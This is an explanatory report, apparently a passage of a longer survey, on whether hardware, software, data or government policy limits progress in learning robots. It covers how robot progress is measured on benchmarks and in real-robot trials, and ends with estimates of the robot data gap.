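# What limits progress in robotics: hardware, software, data or government policy

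## Robots that learn, and what it means for one input to hold them back

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a robot arm, a vehicle or a humanoid. A conventional industrial robot repeats motions that an engineer programmed. A robot that learns gets its movements from examples and practice, so in principle one machine could do many jobs, even with objects and in rooms that were not in its training data.

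Robots that learn have improved, but more slowly than AI systems that work only on computers. Learned manipulation (handling objects, as opposed to moving around) still happens mostly in laboratories and at controlled sites. Shipments of humanoid robots quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are in labs and showrooms, according to *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026).

People who study robotics disagree about what holds it back. VerWey (2026), in *Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, stresses that batteries, motors and sensors improve far more slowly than algorithms, and that factories for them need patient investors. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) focuses on data. The text and images needed to train language and image models were already on the internet, while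 recordings of robot movements remain scarce and people have to make them. Others blame the control software, or export controls and import bans.

Identifying which input holds robots back matters because the answer guides spending and legislation. If data is scarce, a company should pay people to record demonstrations, and a ban on foreign motors would do it little harm. If motors are the constraint, those recordings will go unused. The answer also affects forecasts, because better research might solve a software problem in months but probably would not end a shortage of precision gears that quickly.

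### From sensor to motor and back

A learning robot works in a loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, a program called the controller turns the measurements into a movement, actuators carry out the movement, and the sensors measure what changed. Roboticists also call the controller a "policy". In a robotics paper, "policy learning" means training a controller, and a "policy failure" might be a robot dropping a cup. The term is easy to confuse with government policy, which means the laws and rules that affect robots, such as tariffs, subsidies and safety standards.

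Robots combine several sensors because each misses something that another can detect. A camera on the head sees the whole workspace, but the hand can block its view of the point of contact. A camera on the wrist follows the hand, but its view moves with the arm. Encoders measure the angle of each joint, which the controller can use to work out where the hand is, but not whether the cup it is holding is slipping. To detect slipping, some robots have touch sensors, such as a soft skin with a tiny camera behind it that films how the skin deforms.

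The controller usually has layers that run at different speeds. *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026), a book-length survey of the field, describes a learned controller that picks a grasp or a movement, a local controller that follows that target, and a motor drive that regulates the current in the motor's windings. Many recent systems add a planner on top. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, one model breaks a request into steps, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and words into motor control (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). A vision-language-action model builds on a model of images and text and outputs movements. It is a kind of robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular robots and tasks. The planner can hand execution to any vision-language-action model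 (Hansen and Xu, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

Robots use layers of control because of delay. Sensing, communication, computation and the motor's own response all take time, and in a simple feedback loop a total delay Δ makes the correction lag the motion by a phase of ωΔ, where ω is the motion's angular frequency. For an arm that wobbles five times a second, a delay of 50 milliseconds is a quarter of a cycle, so the arm has moved by the time the correction arrives. Delay matters even more during contact, when small errors can produce large forces. If hand and object together have a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, an error of one millimetre produces a force of about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of ten kilograms. The robot can reduce this force by behaving like a weaker spring, but only if fast feedback close to the motor keeps up. Large models can issue commands quickly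 by predicting a short sequence of movements and playing it out, but this does not by itself let them react quickly to something new.

An actuator is the unit that moves a joint, usually an electric motor with gears or a screw drive. Gears let a small, fast motor turn a heavy joint. With a ten-to-one reduction, the joint gets nearly ten times the motor's torque at a tenth of its speed, but the rotor's inertia is multiplied by a hundred at the joint, so the arm yields less readily when it hits something. Heat, which grows roughly with the square of the current, also limits the motor, so a joint can briefly lift a load that it cannot hold for long.

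A robot's failure does not by itself show which part caused it. When a controller commands torque from a hot motor, the movement may be late or incomplete, which from the outside looks like a bad controller. Shanghai AI Laboratory warns that a learning system can make the same mistake and treat a motor at its limit, or a delayed measurement, as an error in the plan.

### Training, and where the data come from

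Developers train a large controller in two phases, pretraining on broad data and then post-training on the task at hand. In pretraining, captioned pictures from the internet supply knowledge of objects and words, video shows the order of steps in a task, and recordings from robots supply the commands. Because each source lacks something, the training procedure scores the model only on what a source contains. A captioned photograph, for example, includes no movement to predict, so the model's score on that example leaves out movement.

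Post-training usually begins with imitation, in which the model is trained on demonstrations of a task until its movements match the demonstrator's. These demonstrations cover only the situations a skilled demonstrator gets into. A robot that misjudges a cup's position by a centimetre ends up in a situation that no demonstration covers, its next movement is worse, and the errors compound. One remedy, called DAgger, is to run the model on the robot, have a person supply the right movement wherever the robot strays, and add these corrections to the training data. Reinforcement learning goes further by scoring the results of the robot's own attempts, so the model can become faster or more precise than its demonstrators.

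After good pretraining, the second phase can need very little data. Parada reports that the smallest model in the Gemini Robotics 2 family adapts to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Pretraining needs much more data, which developers get in four main ways.

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely while the system records everything the robot senses and every command it receives. These recordings exactly match the robot's own sensors and controls, but every hour of recording ties up a robot and an operator.

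With wearable capture, people record their hand movements and views without a robot, using worn or hand-held devices. *HIL-UMI* (2026) describes one such device, a portable gripper that logs what a robot's own gripper would see and do. *PDRVLA* (2026) points out that such recordings lack commands for a robot's joints. Developers have to work from the gripper's position and angle, and check that a given arm can reach them.

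In simulation, a physics program computes the outcome of each movement. Developers can repeat the same slip a thousand times and read the exact forces and positions, but simulated friction only approximates real friction. The sim-to-real gap is the performance a controller loses when developers transfer it from the simulator to a real robot.

Video of people, from head-mounted cameras or the internet, is the most plentiful source of training data but the least complete. It shows what people do with objects and in what order, but it doesn't record contact forces or any robot actions.

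Most projects mix these sources. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026), for example, combined 218.9 hours of teleoperation on 20 tasks with 76.8 hours of wearable video. The video had no movement labels and was used only for pretraining, but it included 11 tasks that nobody had recorded on a robot.

### Three inputs, and government policy

Progress in robots that learn depends on hardware, control software and data. Hardware is the robot's body, whose parts VerWey lists as structure, actuators, power supply, sensors and onboard computers. Control software here includes the controller, the methods for building it and the computing power to train it. Data are the recorded or simulated examples used in training.

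The three inputs overlap. *AIRoA-0* (2026) notes that the amount of data from robots grows with the number of robots, so a shortage of arms can show up as a shortage of data. A simulator turns computing power into data. Mechanical design can also replace software. A slightly springy fixture guides a crooked peg into its hole, and a hand with fewer motors than joints wraps around an object without a program calculating each finger's position. The more easily another input can replace the scarce one, the less the shortage limits progress.

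Government policy differs from hardware, software and data because it is not part of the robot. It can change the price or supply of the other three, as when a tariff makes motors more expensive, an export control cuts off training chips or a subsidy pays for a data-collection centre. It can also permit or forbid the use of the finished machine. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005), a paper on why some countries stay poor, treats government measures that affect prices as wedges between what an activity is worth to society and what it pays the person who undertakes it. A tax on investment is such a wedge. So is a market failure that no government caused, such as when a firm pays for knowledge that then spills over to its competitors. A tariff on motors is therefore best counted as a cause of a hardware shortage, and that shortage matters only as much as hardware limits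 progress.

### When an input binds

The binding input is the one that would speed progress most if we had a little more of it and the same amount of the others. The idea comes from the same paper, in which Hausmann and colleagues advise governments to ease the constraint whose easing has the largest direct effect, rather than pursue the longest list of reforms or even tackle the largest distortion. They give the example of a country with very high taxes on foreign borrowing. The distortion is huge, but if firms have no projects worth financing, abolishing the tax does next to nothing for growth.

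A scarce or expensive input does not necessarily limit progress, though arguments about robots often assume it does. Robot data is expensive because collecting it takes physical machines, human operators and a lot of time, and the results differ from one robot body to the next (*Foundation Models in Robotics*, 2026). Yet another hour of recordings might add little. *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026) argues that much humanoid data does not accumulate, because each laboratory records under its own unstated assumptions about the robot's shape, its sensors and what counts as a failure. Where that is so, a common format would help more than ten thousand extra hours of recordings. A cheap part, meanwhile, can limit progress if the only factory that makes it is at full capacity.

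"A little more" of an input can mean one per cent more of it or one more dollar spent on it, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose one per cent more data speeds progress twice as much as one per cent more hardware but costs ten times as much. Data is then the binding input under the definition, but a firm with a fixed budget should still buy hardware. The percentage measure is better for diagnosis, and the dollar measure is better for deciding what to do.

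A standard formula from economics makes the idea exact:

Y = [Σ aᵢxᵢ^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is the speed of progress, xᵢ is the amount of input i, and the weights aᵢ, which add up to 1, measure how much each input matters. The exponent r, which is at most 1, measures how well the inputs can replace one another. At r = 1 they are perfect substitutes. When r is below zero they are poor substitutes, and an input that stays fixed puts a ceiling on Y no matter how much the others increase. As r falls towards minus infinity, the formula approaches Y = min(xᵢ), so the smallest input alone determines the speed of progress.

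Take three inputs with equal weights, and let data stand at 1, hardware at 4 and software at 4. With r = −1, the bracket is a third of (1 + ¼ + ¼), or ½, and Y is 2. Doubling the data raises Y to 3. Doubling the hardware raises it only to about 2.2. Even unlimited hardware and software together would bring Y no higher than 3, which is what one doubling of the data achieves. The same starting point looks quite different under other values of r:

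| r | Y at the start | Y with data doubled | Y with hardware doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect substitutes) | 3 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 0 (in the limit) | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | 2.2 |
| minus infinity (the minimum) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Data are equally scarce in every row, but they hold robots back only in the bottom two. When inputs are perfect substitutes, doubling the scarce one helps least. So anyone who argues that data hold robots back because we have little robot data assumes, usually without saying so, that simulation, better controllers and better hands are poor substitutes for more data.

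The binding input also changes. With r still at −1, raising data from 1 to 8 increases Y from 2 to 4.8. Doubling data again would then raise Y to only 5.3, whereas doubling either hardware or software would raise it to 6. Relieving one shortage exposes the next, so a diagnosis that was right two years ago can be wrong today.

The formula is only a rough guide. Hardware and data have no natural units, so the 1 and the 4 above are illustrations. In practice, researchers can observe how progress responds when one input changes. Using a single r also treats every pair of inputs as equally easy to substitute, although simulation surely replaces robot recordings more easily than it replaces motors. The results depend heavily on r. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the two-input version to AI research, with researchers' labour and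 computing power as the inputs. Economists' estimates of r, mostly from other industries, run from about −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights and computing power fixed, unlimited labour could speed up research at most twofold if r is −1, and at most about a hundredfold if it is −0.15. Those estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of the inputs varied only about twofold, so nobody has tested the formula across the large changes that people want to use it for.

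Forethought also raises a deeper objection. The formula with a negative r describes a process limited by its weakest input, but when there are several separate routes to the same goal, the strongest route determines the result. This seems a fair point about robots, since a shortage of teleoperation data is no obstacle to a laboratory that can get the same skill from hand-held recordings. *AIRoA-0* cites one project reporting that a controller post-trained on hand-held recordings alone matched one that used teleoperation data from the test scene itself.

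### Progress in what, where and by when

Y could stand for at least four kinds of progress in robotics: what the best robot can do, how reliably it does it, how much that costs, and how many robots are in use. Each has its own weights and its own r, so the same input need not limit all four.

A single success is enough to show that a robot can do a task. Gemini Robotics 2, for example, can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand, which is a real advance. Doing tasks reliably is harder. The company Figure reports that its humanoids finished 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes, counting only tasks done from start to end (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). Long tasks are hard because the chance of failure accumulates with each step. A ten-step job succeeds about 90% of the time if each step works 99% of the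 time, but only about 60% of the time if each step works 95% of the time. Training on demonstrations of new tasks may extend what a robot can do without making it more reliable. The useful data for reliability are rare failures and recoveries, which large datasets tend to leave out. Part of the trouble may also be worn touch sensors or hot motors, which no dataset can fix.

Cost depends on different things. VerWey puts the price of a humanoid at $50,000 to $500,000 and that of an industrial arm at $20,000 to $150,000. More training data will not make the gearboxes cheaper, though a better controller might let a robot work with cheaper ones. The number of robots in use depends on all three of the other outcomes and on government permission. If the law forbids a machine in a workplace, none can be used there, whatever its abilities and price.

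The limiting input can also differ between countries. Hausmann and colleagues based their method on the observation that a reform that greatly helps one country may do little in another, or even harm it. According to VerWey, Chinese firms are taking the lead in key hardware components and China leads the world in robot installations, while American firms had a head start in robot foundation models and American robotics companies attract the most investment. This suggests that an extra supply of motors would help an American robot maker more than a Chinese one. Trade makes this difference less clear, because an American laboratory can buy a Chinese robot arm as long as both governments allow it. Government policy may therefore determine whether a country has a shortage.

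Given more time, people find ways to use less of whatever input is scarce, and estimates of r over long periods are closer to zero than estimates over a year or so. Forethought borrows the economist Charles Jones's explanation that an industry that suddenly gets much more of one input cannot use it well at first, but later reorganises production around it. In the table, this is a move from the row for −1 to the row for 0, where the advantage of adding data disappears. Hand-held grippers, which developers took up because robots and operators were too few, seem to be a small example of this adaptation. But the inputs also grow at different speeds. A firm can record thousands of hours of demonstrations in months, whereas a new actuator and the factory to build it take years. Data could therefore be the main limit this year, and hardware for most of the decade after.

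## How progress in robots is measured

Different inputs can limit different kinds of progress, so what a researcher identifies as the limit depends on what they measure. Suppose a laboratory doubles the recordings it uses to train a robot, and the robot can then handle twice as many unfamiliar objects at the same speed as before. A researcher who counts unfamiliar objects will conclude that data was the limit, while one who counts parcels sorted per hour will conclude that more data made no difference.

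### What each measure tracks

The usual measures relate to ability, reliability, cost and the number of robots in use roughly as follows.

| Measure | Definition | What it mainly tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | completed attempts divided by all attempts | reliability |
| Transfer | success with objects, places, tasks or robots absent from the training data | ability |
| Task speed | time from the start of an attempt to its end | cost |
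| Throughput | completed tasks per hour, with delays and retries counted | cost |
| Intervention rate | how often a person must step in, per hour or per task | reliability, and cost through wages |
| Time between failures | operating hours divided by the number of failures | reliability, including that of the body |
| Cost per task | machine, energy, computing and labour per completed task | cost |

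None of these measures shows how many robots are in use, which has to be counted separately. Robots' abilities are also hard to judge from averages. Epoch AI, a research group, instead judges each task by the robot that does it best, so one excellent machine is enough to show that robots can do the task well.

A small change in one measure can mean a large change in another. An arm that handles 300 items an hour with 99% success fails three times an hour, or once every 20 minutes. If each failure takes a person two minutes to clear, one attendant can look after at most ten such arms. At 99.9% success the limit is a hundred arms, so a gain of less than one percentage point cuts the labour tenfold. Slowing the arm to 100 items an hour also triples the time between failures, even though the controller is no better.

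A robot's success rate also affects the cost of each completed task. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, each success costs c/p on average, excluding any damage the robot causes.

### How many trials a claim needs

If a robot's true failure rate is f, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, so that is the highest failure rate consistent with n straight successes at 95% confidence. A robot with no failures in 200 trials could still fail 1.5% of the time. Showing that it succeeds at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or roughly 4,740 if there is one failure. The fast arm could do 3,000 trials in ten hours, but a household robot that needs ten minutes per attempt, including the time to put everything back, would take 500 hours.

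Reliability is harder to achieve on long tasks because the chance of failure grows with each step. For a ten-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Comparing two controllers takes even more trials. A laboratory needs about 390 trials of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. Detecting an improvement from 99% to 99.5%, which would halve the number of failures, takes about 4,700 trials of each. Many robotics papers report ten or twenty trials per task. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

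All this assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. Two hundred attempts in one afternoon, with the same cup under the same lamp, are weak evidence of how a robot will handle other cups. Wear is a harder problem. A robot that runs T hours without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 3/T per hour, so showing a thousand hours between failures takes 3,000 robot-hours without a failure. Thirty robots could supply those in 100 hours each, but the test would miss a gearbox that wears out after 500 hours. Short tests therefore expose control problems much more readily than weak hardware, which probably biases the literature towards blaming software and data.

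Researchers can run fewer trials if they give partial credit and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that this needs up to 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size, with the same protection against false conclusions. But partial credit measures something slightly different from success. In a laptop-closing test in *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model MolmoAct2 got the lid at least nearly shut in 24 of 25 trials but fully shut it in only seven. Its progress score was 80% and its success rate 28%. The progress score helps researchers find where the controller goes wrong, but a customer would care about the success rate.

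### A careful experiment

Few robotics studies meet these standards. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by the Toyota Research Institute's LBM team (2025), comes close. A large behavior model is the institute's name for a robot foundation model that learns from demonstrations of many tasks. The team tested whether pretraining on many tasks helps, compared with training a controller from scratch on one task. It pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and ran 1,800 trials on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, controller and condition. In simulation, it usually ran 200 per combination.

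To keep the comparison fair, the team divided the real trials into bundles. Each bundle had one trial for each controller, all starting from the same arrangement of objects. The team randomized the order within each bundle so that a change in the light or a warming motor would not always affect the same controller. The person running the robot did not know which controller was active. Before each trial, this person saw the live camera image overlaid on an image of the desired scene and moved the objects until the two matched.

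Evaluators also answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other staff then rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed about success in 2.31% of them. That error rate is low, but higher than the 1% failure rate of a robot that works 99% of the time. Verifying that a robot is very reliable will therefore require better scoring as well as more trials.

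To express uncertainty, the team first assumed that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, then updated that assumption with the results. After s successes in n trials, this gives a distribution with mean (s + 1)/(n + 2). If all fifty trials fail, the estimated success rate is about 2%, with a spread around it, because fifty trials cannot show that success is impossible. When the team compared several controllers, it made each test stricter to keep the chance of finding any false difference within a task at about 5%.

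The pretrained models did better on average once the team had post-trained them on the task being tested, but the advantage on individual tasks was often too small to detect. The post-trained model was clearly better in only three of 16 simulated tasks from its pretraining under ordinary conditions. It was clearly better in ten when the team changed the conditions, so a test that stayed close to the training data would have missed most of the benefit.

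The team also found that pretraining replaces some of the data needed for a particular task. In simulation, a pretrained model needed less than 30% of the demonstrations to match a controller trained from scratch. On a real robot that set a breakfast table, a pretrained model given 15% of the demonstrations beat a controller trained on all of them. So a shortage of recordings for one task may be weak evidence that robot data as a whole is scarce.

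The study has limits, most of which the team points out. Its intervals describe particular trained models and don't account for random variation between training runs, so retraining might give somewhat different results. The team found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data only after finishing the evaluation. It also deliberately made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences are easiest to see. A 50% success rate therefore partly reflects the team's choice of tasks and can't be meaningfully compared with another laboratory's 80%.

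### Videos, challenges and public competitions

Demonstration videos are weak evidence of how reliable a robot is. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot does badly, with cuts that hide pauses. Without the number of attempts, a video shows at most that the success rate is above zero. Long runs without failure, such as those the company Generalist reports for its model GEN-1, are much stronger evidence because the number of attempts is known.

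Still, a single real success can refute a claim that something is impossible. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how robots beat a set of household challenges within months. The man who devised the challenges had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, using more demonstrations. "I wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators," he said. Regardless of how often the robots succeed, data replaced hardware that an expert had thought essential.

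Public competitions make it harder to hide failures. Newman values the World Humanoid Robot Games for this reason, and saw impressive feats and many spectacular failures in the few videos he watched. But the feats did not demonstrate many abilities that a general-purpose worker would need. A competition also gives each robot few attempts, so by the arithmetic above, its results can rank the entrants on the day but are weak evidence of their reliability.

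### Simulated benchmarks

A simulator can run thousands of trials cheaply and restore each scene exactly, but many simulated benchmarks have become too easy or don't test how models handle new conditions. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (2026), models without large-scale robot pretraining match or beat pretrained ones on the standard benchmarks, where test scenes resemble the training scenes. Anyone relying on those benchmarks would conclude that more robot data doesn't help. The team argues for tests with changed scenes, unfamiliar instructions and different robots, on which its own pretrained model does far better than its rivals. The team has an interest in that conclusion, but Toyota's results under changed conditions point the same way.

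Newer benchmarks are much harder. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 controllers on 42 simulated tasks, some of which require the robot to remember what it saw earlier or to ignore up to 25 stray objects. In July 2026 the best controller succeeded 8.8% of the time, while expert operators steering the simulated robot succeeded 76% of the time. On 18 tasks with real robots, the best of ten controllers succeeded 12.8% of the time and the human operators 100%.

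The human operators achieved that score with the same arms and grippers, so the controllers, rather than the hardware, limited the robots' performance on these 18 tasks. This finding cannot be extended to tasks in general, because the benchmark leaves out tasks that the hardware makes impossible. Benchmark designers need human demonstrations as training data, so they choose tasks that a person can do through the robot.

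The evidence that simulated scores predict real ones is mixed. NVIDIA reports that controller rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with ratings from RoboArena, which tests controllers on real robots at seven universities and institutes. For the ten controllers that Chen and colleagues tested both in simulation and on real robots in *RoboDojo*, the rank correlation is only about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. InternVLA-A1 came second on the real robots but eighth in simulation. With so few controllers, even this correlation could be partly chance. A simulator that ranks controllers correctly can still get their success rates wrong, because it simplifies friction and can pause the simulated world while a slow model computes its next move.

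### Shared tests on real robots

The largest test on real robots so far is *RoboColosseum*, which ran for 41 days in September and October 2026. Nguyen and colleagues sent full-time operators to 124 sites, including homes, libraries, food courts and factories. At each site, an operator invented a task using whatever was there. Two anonymous controllers then attempted it one after the other, on the same robot and from the same starting arrangement. The 5,699 comparisons covered five vision-language-action models and three general AI models.

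Because the controllers faced different tasks, raw success rates would favour whichever had the easier ones. The team therefore estimated an ability θ for each controller and a difficulty β for each task, from the formula

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A controller whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The task's estimated difficulty rises if both controllers fail and falls if both succeed. The published ratings use the chess rating scale, on which a controller rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of success on the same task.

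No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any of the six task categories, which ranged from picking up objects to using tools. Success averaged 30.7% on tasks that operators had rated easy (1 to 4 out of 10) and 0.4% on the hardest (9 or 10).

The results change a lot when controllers are first trained on the test tasks. In a second part of the study, Nguyen and colleagues gave each of the five vision-language-action models 100 demonstrations of each task, recorded at the test site on the same robot. The best model, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, then succeeded in 93.6% of trials with a two-armed robot and 84% with a single research arm. On the Unitree G1 humanoid, all 625 trials failed, even though human operators controlling the same robot had recorded 100 demonstrations of each of the five tasks. The humanoid's body was therefore capable of the tasks under human control, though perhaps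 slowly and after several tries.

The ranking also changed. With the single research arm, π0.5 was last of the five models before post-training and first after it, and only three of the ten pairs of models kept their order. The two parts used different tasks and different versions of the models, so this does not prove that general skill and quick learning are separate abilities. But when an experiment adds data, which method does better can easily depend on whether the models are tested before or after post-training.

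Even thousands of trials leave some rankings uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into two halves and ranked the controllers separately in each. For the research arm and the two-armed robot, about 85% of pairs of controllers came out in the same order in both halves. For a cheap arm called SO-101, only 59% did, and chance alone would give 50%. Over the whole study, it took about 1,100 comparisons for a ranking to agree 90% with the final one, and about 4,800 to agree 95%. Choosing the most uncertain pairs to test next reduced the number needed for 90% agreement to between 400 and 500.

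Most of the cost of testing is labour, since someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. *ScaleEvals* (2026) tries to avoid this by letting the robot keep handling five to seven objects inside acrylic barriers, with no one resetting the scene. This could make large samples affordable, but only for tasks that the robot can undo or that don't need undoing, which excludes tasks like cracking eggs.

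### General AI models at the controls

In the second half of 2026, some of the best scores came from general AI models that were not built to control robots. These models use images from the robot's cameras, write code to move it and correct the code when something goes wrong. *RoboColosseum* includes 901 comparisons between one of these models and a vision-language-action model. The general model made more progress in 394 of them, made less in 265 and tied in the other 242.

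Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of this kind from late November. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in the head, on ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, the model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes, each with a different room, layout and lighting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra's lead over Fable is larger than chance would usually produce, but the gap between Fable and Sol could easily be luck.

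The total of 61 combines very uneven results. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes. A different set of ten tasks could have produced a total of 30 or 90, so the choice of tasks creates much more uncertainty than the ten points or so in either direction from running only 100 episodes.

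The same model, GPT-6.2 Astra, also did well on real robots. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, the robotics company XDOF tested it on 16 two-armed tasks, with 30 trials of each. It succeeded in 41.2% of trials, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, a gain far too large to attribute to chance. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials.

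Scores like these depend on both the model and the interface. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but completed real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The choice of test matters at least as much. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% on a simulated benchmark named RoboColiseum. In the similarly named *RoboColosseum*, which used real robots in unprepared environments, the same model scored no more than 13%.

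### One curve for all progress

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-model evaluation company Playground, combines results from many benchmarks into one rating to track progress on a single curve. Each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of outscoring a rival by ten. The best model's odds of outscoring π0, the leader in October 2024, doubled about every five months for two years. Since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks, and GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of outscoring π0 are now about 100 to 1.

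The acceleration is real, but the five-week figure is fragile because it rests on less than three months of data, and two models released eight days apart account for 281 points of the rise. Dedicated robot models are still on the slower trend. The rating also only compares models with each other, so a model can beat π0 a hundred times out of 101 and still perform poorly. In one benchmark, the top language model succeeds in only one in ten attempts at the hardest real-robot tasks. Each finished task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Most of that money goes on failed attempts, since a single attempt costs only about $11.50 by the c/p formula. Playground calculates that if the recent pace lasts another year, the same tasks will cost about $12 each, purely because the model fails less.

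Playground's curve suggests that recent progress has come from control software, because the leading models improved while the robots stayed the same. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, and Playground suspects that the AI companies have been training their models specifically for robots. If so, some of the gain comes from data, but the index can't separate the effect of data from that of software.

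Task length is another possible measure. The research group METR rates AI models on computer tasks by the length of task, in human working time, that they can complete half the time. This would summarize reliability well for a robot whose steps were all alike. With 99% success per step, it would complete a 69-step task half the time, and with 99.9%, a task of about 690 steps. But physical steps are rarely alike. Putting laundry into a machine takes a person a minute, yet every model that Artificial Analysis tested failed to do it. An ordinary factory robot can weld all night, so it would rank far ahead on task length.

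Levels of autonomy, like those for self-driving cars, describe who is in control and who must be ready to take over. They are useful for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong, but they are too coarse to measure progress, since a robot can improve for years within one level. They also leave out what the robot does. A robot that cooks dinner with a person standing by would be a much greater achievement than a robot vacuum cleaner, but it would be on a lower level because the vacuum cleaner needs no supervision.

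The number of hours a robot works without human help is the measure closest to what an employer wants to know. It covers hardware as well as software, because a broken finger ends the run just as a bad decision does. But an operator can increase the number by slowing the robot down, removing awkward items or waiting longer before stepping in. The figure is informative only if the tester keeps the task, speed, site and rule for intervening the same. It is then a good measure of performance on one job, but measuring general progress over time would require a representative set of jobs, which nobody has agreed on.

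### Robots shipped and money invested

Shipments and investment are easy to count, which may be why they appear so often in arguments about progress, but neither is a good measure of what robots can do. Production of humanoids has grown quickly, but Sellers reported that most of those shipped are in laboratories and showrooms. A laboratory may buy a robot for research because the robot cannot yet do anything useful. Shipments also rise when prices fall or a government subsidises purchases, even if the robots have not improved.

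Investment measures what investors expect. It also helps pay for data, software and hardware, so treating it as progress confuses an input with the result. A misleading video can increase investment without any robot having improved.

Either measure would also bias conclusions about what limits robots. An import ban can cut shipments within weeks without making the robots already in the country work any worse. Anyone who judges progress by shipments is therefore likely to conclude that government policy is the main limit, even where better controllers would improve robots' abilities far more.

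## Expert arguments and estimates of the data shortage

The best-known estimate of how much data robots lack is 100,000 years. It comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (Goldberg, 2025), published in *Science Robotics* in August 2025. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting machines.

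### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg converts both kinds of data into time. For language and image models, he uses the time a person would need to read the text and look at the pictures in the training data, which he puts at 100,000 years. He takes this figure from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show the calculation, but the text part is easy to reconstruct. Models split text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would read about 168 million tokens a year, or about 17 trillion in 100,000 years. This fits the training data of recent models, the largest of which use tens of trillions of tokens (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*).

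For robots, Goldberg counts only recordings that combine video with the robot's motion commands. The largest such dataset reported at the time held about one year of data, which many pairs of robots and operators had recorded in less than a year. He wrote that collecting a dataset the size of ChatGPT's at that rate would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg doubts that simulation or internet video can make up for the data shortage. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips. Manipulation is harder to simulate because it depends on tiny deformations where the gripper meets the object, and on friction that varies with microscopic details of the surface. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can track the hands and objects in it only approximately. Goldberg does not expect anyone to recover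 precise finger movements from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future.

Goldberg proposes collecting more data by putting robots to work and recording what they do. Most industrial robots don't produce useful data because they repeat the same weld or spray. He would start with jobs in which the objects vary but the task and surroundings hardly change, such as sorting parcels, and then move on to related jobs. To make robots reliable enough for customers to buy, he would combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, meaning separate modules based on geometry and physics that engineers can test and replace one at a time. As examples, he cites Waymo's robot taxis and his own company's sorting machines, which had gathered 22 years of data in four years.

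Goldberg discloses a financial interest in this remedy, but his argument does not depend on it. He expects systems that learn everything from data to win eventually, though he disagrees with their supporters about how soon.

### How fast the gap could close

The 100,000-year forecast assumes that nobody ever buys more robots or hires more operators, an assumption that proved false within three months. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) reported 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation, or about 31 years, and growth of more than 10,000 hours a week. By April 2026 Generalist had over 500,000 hours, or about 57 years.

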